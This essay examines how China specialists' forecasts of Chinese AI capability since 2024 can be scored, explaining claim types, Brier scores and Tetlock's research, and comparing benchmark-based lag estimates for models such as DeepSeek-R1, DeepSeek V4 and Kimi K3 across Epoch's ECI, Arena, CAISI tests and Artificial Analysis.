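# How China specialists' forecasts of Chinese AI capability have fared since 2024

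## What was forecast, by whom, and how it can be scored

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. When the American company OpenAI introduced them to the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022, American companies had a wide lead over Chinese ones. Analysts, officials and executives began to say publicly how wide the lead was and whether it would last. Some of the most quoted statements came from China specialists, meaning analysts who rely on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork or long study of China's technology sector. These statements can be checked against developments since 2024, including benchmark results, the V3 and R1 models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released around the start of 2025, and the output of Huawei's Ascend chips.

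In early 2023 there was little serious doubt that the United States led China in AI. That May, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models, while the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a model with a 300-point lead is expected to win about 85% of the votes. In March 2023, China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, conceded that "China must wait" for results like ChatGPT's, as The Nation reported in *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower*.

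The Chinese side of the comparison consists of many companies. Baidu launched Ernie Bot, an early competitor to ChatGPT, in March 2023. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, ByteDance makes the Doubao chatbot, and Tencent has its own models. The younger firms include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai. Huawei also trains models, but it matters more as the maker of Ascend, a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Graylin writes that these developers compete far more than they coordinate, though the state can still steer them when it sees a critical national interest.

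Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and run or modify the model on their own machines. The leading American companies mostly keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access. Chinese companies may also become more restrictive. In a 2026 article for the Hudson Institute, Jason Hsu pointed to reports that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models.

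Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of prompts. Graylin says most or all labs do this to each other. Kyle Chan, a China analyst at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only so much. The practice complicates any forecast about catching up, since a lab that learns from the leader's outputs can stay close behind for years without being able to overtake it.

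Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China to try to hold back Chinese developers. In October 2023 the Commerce Department widened the rules to cover the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the first limits. Even specialists can get the details wrong. The Center for Humane Technology attached a correction to a podcast in which Jeffrey Ding, one of the best-known China specialists, said that the chip rules covered only military users. Sellers need a licence for any user based in China.

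Chinese developers have far less computing power ("compute") than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Some of that gap comes from smaller budgets rather than legal restrictions. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

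### Why the size of the gap became a political question

The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are in a contest for advanced AI that one side must win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restrictions on American companies would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2026 President Trump cancelled an order on testing new models hours before the signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. He signed a slimmer version two weeks later.

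Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI are also used to argue about regulation. Critics of the race narrative have rejected fear of China as a reason to leave AI unregulated, but on the basis of nearly opposite estimates. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, argued that Chinese LLMs trailed so badly that Washington could regulate without fear of losing the lead. Matt Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, argued that China had largely caught up under the world's most burdensome AI rules, so regulation and competitiveness must be compatible. Graylin, in spring 2026, put the gap at roughly two to three months and concluded that there was no lasting advantage to win.

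So nobody can infer a person's estimate of the gap from their politics. If the estimate is wrong, the policy argument loses one of its premises but may still hold.

### Specialists and critics are different groups

Knowing China well and rejecting the race narrative are separate things, and it is easy to run them together.

Ding does both. As he explained in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* in June 2023, he is an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University and publishes a weekly newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. His scepticism dates back to at least 2019, when Vanian's *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* presented him as the counterpoint to talk of an arms race. Sheehan, an equally clear case, is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who specialises in China's AI ecosystem and co-directs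 a programme that works from Chinese-language sources and fieldwork.

Helen Toner's fieldwork in China and her research on Chinese models qualify her as a China specialist, but she is an AI policy expert first. The Wire China (2024) described her as a policy researcher by trade and a leading advocate of AI regulation, and she sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she said that she had spent nine months in Beijing in 2018 studying Mandarin and the local AI ecosystem, and that she comes from the AI safety community, which worries about catastrophic harm from advanced AI. She has worked at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that employs many China specialists, since its founding in 2019.

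Graylin is a practitioner rather than an academic. He says he has spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, and he is an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he called the idea that China will not slow down if America does "complete BS".

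Other China specialists accept the race framing. Jordan Schneider, who founded the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in 2017, told Toner that he had long thought a US-China AI race was inevitable and that in many ways it had already happened. He recalled spending years trying to persuade people that competition with China mattered at all.

Some critics of the race narrative do not claim to be China specialists. Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist whose newsletter, Obsolete, covers capitalism, geopolitics and AI. His November 2024 article, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, rests on a close reading of a US congressional commission's report and of translated Chinese documents. Gwern Branwen is the pen name of an independent essayist on AI. His comment on Lovely's article includes the sentence "There is no race" and relays what the physicist Steve Hsu said after meeting investors,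 officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Gwern points out that Hsu is a long-time China hawk, which makes his account more interesting, but it is still one traveller's impressions, reported second-hand. If Gwern is wrong, that should not count against the forecasts of specialists such as Sheehan.

### Four kinds of claim

A **level claim** is an estimate of how far behind China is now. In 2026, for example, Graylin put the gap at "two to three months", while Brookings put it at "several months or more".

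A claim about how capable Chinese AI is now counts as a forecast only if it gives a time horizon or implies a trend. The claim that China is "two years behind" can be read in two ways. It can mean that today's best Chinese model scores what the best American model scored two years ago, which anyone can check now. It can also mean that no Chinese model will match today's best American model for another two years, which is a forecast. The two readings agree only if the lag, the time between the first US model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to reach it, stays constant.

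In the most quoted estimate of 2023, Chinese researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding that Chinese LLMs were "at least two or three years" behind. On the forward reading, this meant that no Chinese model would equal GPT-4, released in March 2023, until March 2025 at the earliest.

A **trend claim** states that the gap will widen, hold or narrow. In June 2026 Sheehan wrote that American companies' greater access to capital and computing power was "structurally tilting the playing field back in their favor", which gives a direction and a cause but no date. In the same article he recalls that in mid-2023 the gap "appeared poised to widen", and that the opposite happened. That recollection should not count for or against him as a forecast, because he wrote it three years later.

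A **ceiling claim** names an obstacle that will stop China from getting past a given point. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that reliance on reproducing foreign research could make it hard for Chinese companies to take a leading role. They also saw chips as an obstacle, since 17 of the Chinese LLMs they had studied used Nvidia hardware and only three used Chinese-made chips. And they expected censorship to limit chatbots. One Chinese chief executive had joked to Xiao that Chinese models aren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Ceiling claims are often hedged with "could" and "may", but they are most informative when they fail, because they commit the forecaster to a mechanism.

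An **intent claim** concerns what Chinese leaders or companies want, rather than what they can build. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that Lovely criticised, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals or surpasses people across all kinds of mental work). Lovely replied that the commission's 793 pages contained no evidence for this, but added that he was not claiming the opposite. Gwern went further and claimed that China was not racing towards AGI.

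A strong Chinese model cannot settle a claim about China's intent, because a company can build one without any national race behind it. The relevant evidence is conduct, as shown by budgets, official plans, and whether the state has pooled the country's computing power in one project. Transformer's 2026 account finds no concerted move to pool computing power, and notes that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits China only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

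One text often mixes these types. Gwern's comment also includes an estimate of the lag. He thought it highly plausible that the United States would reach AGI "a year (or two at the most)" ahead of China. That estimate needs its own entry because it can turn out wrong even if the claim about intent turns out right, or vice versa.

### How to score a claim

1. **Copy the exact words**, with every hedge and attribution. In June 2023 Ding told an interviewer that Chinese labs had matched GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, about one and a half to two years after its release. The article he co-wrote that same month passed on the estimate of two or three years from Chinese researchers, and then declared in the authors' own voice that China trailed "years, not months". Those are three different commitments, and only the first names the model and the kind of test behind it.

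2. **Date it.** A lag of a year was a low estimate in one season and a high one in another. The date should be that of writing or speaking where it is known.

3. **Assign a type**: level, trend, ceiling or intent. Split the sentence if it holds more than one.

4. **Find the horizon.** Some claims state one. Others imply one, as the forward reading of a lag does. A level claim with neither is a description, and its only fair test is the state of things on the day it appeared.

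5. **Choose the yardstick before looking at the answer**, and choose one that fits. Much of Ding's work concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, as distinct from its invention. He argued in 2023 that China was much weaker at the former. No score on a mathematics test bears on that. Adoption figures do.

6. **Give a verdict.** *Right* means that the outcome matched the claim within its horizon. *Partly right* covers a correct direction with a badly wrong size, or a result that holds on one reasonable yardstick and fails on another. *Wrong* means that the claim failed on any fair reading. *Untestable* is for claims that no observation could contradict, and for conditionals whose condition never came about. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that if innovation slackened elsewhere, Chinese progress would probably slow too. Innovation elsewhere did not slacken, so nobody can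 say whether they were right.

This record begins in 2024, so claims from 2023 belong in a separate column. Including them shows where the argument started, because the debate in 2024 was largely about whether the obstacles listed in 2023 still held. Counting them with the later forecasts would attribute to people views they may have dropped by 2024, and would let a handful of early misses dominate the count. If an analyst repeated a 2023 claim in 2024, the repeated claim gets a new entry.

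### The Brier score

Verdicts in words are coarse. They treat someone who thought an event slightly unlikely in the same way as someone who ruled it out. Where a forecaster gives a probability, the Brier score does better. For one forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a set of forecasts, take the average. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (The original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure, so scores from different sources need a check before anyone compares them.)

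Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state their real beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p. Their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Announcing a probability above or below q therefore makes the expected score worse.

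Suppose a hypothetical forecaster said in early 2024 that there was a 20% chance a Chinese model would match the best US model by the end of 2025. The forecast would score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, which is poor, if that happened, and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which is very good, if it did not.

Two respected sources disagree on whether a Chinese model has caught up with the best American one. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, records that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top US model in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have always lagged by at least four months. The same forecast scores sixteen times worse against one source than against the other, for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's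 judgement. A forecasting question avoids this problem only if it specifies in advance which measure will be used.

Most China specialists never gave a numerical probability, so forecasts such as "years, not months" can't be given a Brier score. A scorer can only judge them qualitatively, because turning that phrase into a 90% probability would mean making up the most important part of the forecast.

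### What Tetlock found about experts

The standard evidence on expert forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who followed a large group of them for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who made about 28,000 predictions, by the count in Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, holding its position or gaining, and the expert spread ten points among them. (Other accounts give a total of 82,361 forecasts, which is almost exactly three times as many and may simply count each outcome separately.)

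The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that the best experts explained no more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while crude extrapolation explained 25% to 30% and sophisticated statistical models explained 47%. The experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

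Expertise on China may not make someone better at forecasting Chinese AI capability. In Tetlock's study, experts forecast no better inside their own field than outside it. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* reports that knowing a little seemed to help, while knowing a lot could make a forecaster less reliable. Better and worse forecasters differed in how they thought. Tetlock called the worse group hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere, and the better group foxes, who combine many small ideas and doubt themselves more. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that when events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs only 19%.

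The same experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that popular summaries tend to leave out, so these findings don't show that expertise is worthless. The economist Bryan Caplan has objected that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, which makes random guessing look better than it is. He argues that experts would do well on questions with absurd options. Collins accepts the point about guessing but answers that simple extrapolation is a fairer comparison, and the experts still lose to it. Human forecasters did better in later work. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition in which the winning team beat the simple average of the crowd, partly through training against common biases. Tetlock's original questions were about politics and economics, so how far the results apply to the progress of a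 technology is an open question.

Specialists' forecasts can still be compared with a simple extrapolation from Ding's own figures. If Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, assuming the same lag for GPT-4 puts the first Chinese equal between September 2024 and March 2025. Anyone can work this out in a minute without knowing Chinese, so a specialist's forecast on the same question has to be more accurate before it counts as evidence of expertise. However, one could equally well extrapolate from the gap in points on some test, or from the speed at which the lag had been shrinking, and get a different date.

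### Why memorable quotations make a bad sample

The obvious way to build a scorecard is to collect the famous lines and see how they aged. This goes wrong at several points.

A sample of well-known quotations will make any profession look more dogmatic and less accurate than it is, because quotations become famous for their certainty. Tetlock observed that a television producer choosing between two experts will pick the one who predicts a coup over the one who sees forces on both sides and expects little change. In his data, the confident experts were also worse forecasters on average.

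Statements also become famous because of what happened next. After DeepSeek's models made headlines in January 2025, people searched for and found statements that China was years behind. Had the models failed, they would have searched for alarmist statements instead. If forty analysts each guess the result of a coin toss, about twenty will be wrong, and an article that quotes five of those twenty will make it seem that the whole profession is always wrong. Quoting only the correct forecasts is also misleading because, as Gardner and Tetlock put it, pundits make so many predictions that "a few are bound to be bull's eyes".

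Forecasts also lose their hedges when they are quoted. Toner, Xiao and Ding are remembered for writing "years, not months" in their 2023 article, but they also wrote there that Chinese AI development "may yet turn a corner". A scorer who uses only the first phrase would be judging a bolder forecast than the one they published.

A fairer method is to choose the forecasters before looking at their claims, and to include those who warned that Americans underestimated China. The scorer would then search everything each of them published in the period, keep the dull statements along with the striking ones, and count a claim only once if its author repeated it in five interviews in the same month. Even then, the written record will always be bolder than the field as a whole, because cautious people make fewer testable claims and much of what specialists think goes into private briefings.

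## What benchmarks show about the gap from 2023 to 2026

A benchmark scores a model's answers to a set of tasks, but most claims about the gap in Chinese AI capability are in months or years. Converting scores into months involves several choices, which people make differently, so two estimates for the same Chinese model can be almost half a year apart.

### Turning a score into a lag

The best models now get nearly everything right on many tests that were too hard for the best models of 2023, and most 2023 models would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for today's. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, from August 2026, therefore divides the history into eras, arguing that no fixed set of benchmarks can compare models across all of them.

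The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by linking the tests statistically. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which exam designers call item response theory. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope a, which is large if scores rise steeply around that point. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

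1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they have few tests in common, as long as other models connect them through shared tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. American models gained about one and a half points a month over that period.

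DeepSeek-R1 is a good example of the next step. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, and in Epoch's table it scores 139.33. The first American model to score that high was OpenAI's o1, at 142.28, which developers could use from 17 December 2024. Counted that way, R1 was 34 days behind. (The table also gives 5 December as o1's publication date, which would make it 46 days.)

But o1 scored well above R1, so an American model with exactly R1's score might have been possible weeks or months earlier. The best American model before o1 was o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024 with a score of 136.44. R1 beat that score 130 days later, so it was between one month and a little over four months behind. The lower figure follows from the definition of lag given earlier, which counts from the first US model to reach the Chinese model's score. Epoch's published minimum of four months fits the higher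 figure, which counts from the last leading US model that the Chinese model had matched or beaten.

The uncertainty in R1's score matters just as much. Its interval runs from 136.87 to 141.20, and Epoch treats two scores as equal if they are within one point of each other. If R1's true capability were at the bottom of the interval, o1-mini, which scored less than half a point below that, would count as its equal, and the first American model to reach R1's level would date from September instead of December. The shorter count would then rise from 34 days to 130, with the same method and release dates. The interval is 4.3 points wide, which is about three months of American progress at the pace above, so a lag calculated from a single model is not precise to the nearest month.

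Epoch repeats the calculation for every day since 2023, using the best Chinese model available that day. The average lag is seven months and the maximum is 14. The lag grows by a day for each day that passes without a better Chinese model, and drops when one appears.

The 14-month gap dates from the start of the series, between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the appearance in May 2024 of the first Chinese model to surpass it on the ECI. That early gap still raises the average, so the seven-month average since 2023 is a poor guide to the gap on any particular date.

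The table also includes no models from 2026. The latest is Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from 17 December 2025. At that point no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. The best Chinese score had barely moved since July, when Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.26, while the best American score had risen from about 147 to 154. On this index, the lag roughly doubled in the year after R1, which convinced many people that China had caught up.

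Epoch later refitted its index, which changed the scores slightly. In the later table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 became the first Chinese model to pass o3, on 27 January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release. Kimi K2.6 followed in April with a score of 151.60. Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to exceed that score, had done so five months earlier.

### Why the AI Index could call the gap closed

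Stanford's AI Index for 2026 describes the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". Its main evidence is Arena ratings, in which the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7%.

The percentage is close to meaningless, because an Arena rating has no natural zero. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes. With a difference of d points, the stronger model should win a share of the votes equal to

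1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 39-point lead, the American model should be preferred by users about 56% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) is about 0.556. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, that prediction would stay the same but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4%.

That is a small lead compared with the 85% expected for GPT-4 in May 2023, so the AI Index is right that users now rate Chinese models much closer to American ones. But this doesn't mean the models are equally capable. People on Arena mostly ask things that they can judge quickly, and once both models answer such questions well, votes depend more on style and chance. A model could be far worse at long programming jobs, for example, and lose few votes.

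A difference of 39 points also can't be converted into months without the date on which an American model first reached a rating of 1,464. The AI Index can therefore be used to score a claim that ordinary users notice little difference between the best American and Chinese models, but not to determine how many months behind China is.

### DeepSeek V4 and the tests nobody could study for

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US government and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release in April 2026 and concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind the frontier. Its overall results were close to those of GPT-5, released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own report had suggested a much smaller lag, with V4 roughly level with GPT-5.4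 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both about two months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and gave each field equal weight. It reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on one public science test to check that it was running V4 properly. It then used a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch's, which gives each task a difficulty but no slope, and plotted each country's best models over time.

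V4 nearly matched OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 96% or 97% on three competition-style tests while GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. The gap was much larger in other areas. Software engineering allows the clearest comparison because CAISI used both a public test and an unpublished one. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's unpublished PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. V4 also scored far lower on a restricted set of visual puzzles, with 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%.

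A developer can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, because the questions and answers circulate online. It can also keep adjusting the model to do well on that kind of question. Neither is possible with a hidden test. But secrecy can't fully explain V4's results, because V4 also trailed badly, 32% to 71%, on hacking challenges that CAISI built from a public platform. (CAISI estimated V4's score there from a subset of the tasks.) PortBench and the hacking challenges both require long sequences of correct steps, which may be V4's weakness.

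CAISI gave GPT-5.5 an overall score of 1,260 and V4 a score of 800. As on Arena, every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, but these are the odds of solving a task rather than winning a vote. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. This broader and harder set of tests showed a very large gap in the same spring that the AI Index called the gap closed.

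The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI had found a widening gap. CAISI wrote that the US frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months. Its text doesn't use the word "widening", which comes from a reading of its chart. The gap in points on a chart of scores can widen while the lag in months stays the same, if the leader's progress is speeding up and the follower matches it after a fixed delay.

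The Decoder objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent measure, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, shows a fairly steady gap. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests models and combines several benchmarks with fixed weights. Suspecting a political agenda is reasonable, since the department that houses CAISI also administers the export controls and outsiders can't audit a private test.

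Still, people with no connection to CAISI have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to score well on public ones. Whatever CAISI's motives, its estimate of eight months is therefore credible for private and difficult tasks.

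Measuring the gap in months on the same index weakens the claim that it is steady. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, based on that index, shows the best open-weight model's lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and falling to 2.2 months with V4 Pro. The estimated lag for V4 alone is therefore 2.2 months or eight, depending on the measure.

CAISI's next evaluation also didn't support the claim that the gap was widening. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, judged the model, released on 16 June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Z.ai had claimed its model was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored 42%, a little below V4 and well below Opus 4.8's 61%.

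Small choices in testing also affect the results. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. That difference is enough to change the models' ranking on tests where every leading model scores above 95%.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and by far the largest open-weight model. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its first place in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's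 Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

There was good evidence for this view. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then seven days old. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

scaling01 looked at what those 35 benchmarks were. Twenty-four tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, meaning to carry out a task over many steps with tools. None tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious test of advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch runs itself, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. The Artificial Analysis index has a similar tilt, since agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight. scaling01 concluded that K3's coding was comparable to that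 of the American frontier but that the results didn't justify calling it a better model overall.

The blogger then calculated the lag on both indices from the nearest American models below and above K3, as in the R1 example. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The ECI figure is provisional because Epoch had not yet published a full score. Scaling01 estimated a score of 155.5 from a handful of early results, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Still, the difference between the two indices is about what one would expect if K3 was strongest in the skills that Artificial Analysis weights most heavily.

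All these lags are backward lags, meaning the age of the leader's model that the follower equals today. scaling01 also projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had provided only to selected organisations in April 2026 and which scaling01 estimated at 161 on the ECI. Extending the Chinese trend line gave a match in March 2027, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. That is a forward lag of 11 months, compared with a backward lag of six months along the same trend lines. The forward lag will be longer than the backward lag when the leader has just made a large jump.

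The trend lines also project different outcomes, with Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis but never on the ECI. Both projections are based on few models, and scaling01 warns that K3 could be either a break in the trend or an outlier.

CAISI tested K3 only for cyber capabilities, using a small set of tasks. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after the model was announced. On 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw in Google Chrome's code into a working attack, K3 never ran code of its own choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest American models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with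 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The two institutes didn't convert this result into a lag in months. Their test contradicts the idea that K3 had erased the American lead in every field, but it can't distinguish a general lag of one month from one of five. CAISI used a much wider set of tests to estimate lags of eight months for DeepSeek V4 and six for GLM-5.2.

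### From summer to December 2026

Many estimates from 2026 compare open-weight with closed models instead of China with the United States. This substitution is usually reasonable for the top of the 2026 ranking, but less so for earlier years, when American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama were also among the leaders. This partly explains why Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for open models in October 2025, while its average for Chinese models was seven months.

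Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of simulations of the measurement error. The lag was six months if the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher. The gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It was seven points in the earlier study. Mozilla also put the lag for Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

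In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In mid-October Epoch estimated the gap at six to seven months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest network. That is a lag of about four months, and the institute judged that its July estimate had "broadly held".

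scaling01's projection for Mythos Preview may prove too slow. By October 2026, two months before the start of its 90% band, a Chinese model had matched a later Mythos model on one dangerous skill. The projection was about general capability, so this result doesn't mean it has failed.

K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index on the day of its release, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) put it 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China clearly led in open models by then.

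*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article published a few days before Raschka's number appeared, gave a much larger one. According to its headline, Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months" because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The headline cites no source for the figure. Since "may fall behind" is a forecast, the figure has to be tested against later measurements and shouldn't be used as a measurement for scoring other people's forecasts.

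No public estimate can fully account for unreleased models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. An unreleased American model far better than any Chinese one doesn't change the backward lag, because no Chinese model has reached its level. It does lengthen the forward lag, because Chinese models have to match it rather than the best public model. Public estimates understate the backward lag only if American companies finish their models well before release and Chinese companies don't. scaling01 suspects this, and argues that K3 looked so strong partly because American companies were holding back their next generation. No public inventory of unreleased Chinese models exists, so the size of this error is unknown.

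### The yardstick for scoring forecasts

The ECI is the best default for claims about Chinese AI in general, because it covers the most kinds of task and uses one method from 2023 onwards. But its direct US-China series ends in December 2025, so for 2026 a scorer has to rely on the open-weight series and on estimates for single models. Artificial Analysis is a better match for claims about everyday usefulness and coding, and CAISI's tests are a better match for claims about difficult work on unfamiliar problems. If a forecaster didn't specify the skill, the forecast should be called right or wrong only if that result holds on both the ECI and at least one other broad measure.

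The broad estimates for 2026 span a fairly wide range, but many claims fall outside it. None of these estimates puts the best Chinese models a year or more behind the best American ones, or ahead of them. Lags in the table are for the best or most recent Chinese model unless the row refers to open-weight models in general.

| Date | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Arena rating | More than 300 points (US model wins about 85% of votes) |
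| May 2024 | ECI, first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 (Epoch AI) | 14 months |
| December 2024 | Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek-V3 (yaroslavvb) | 9.8 months |
| January 2025 | ECI, DeepSeek-R1 | 1 to 4 months |
| 2023 to December 2025 | ECI, average for Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| Most of 2025 | Cyber tests, open-weight models (UK AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| January 2026 | ECI, Kimi K2.5 passes o3 | 9 months |
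| 2026 edition | Arena rating, AI Index | 39 points (US model wins about 56% of votes) |
| January to May 2026 | ECI, open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
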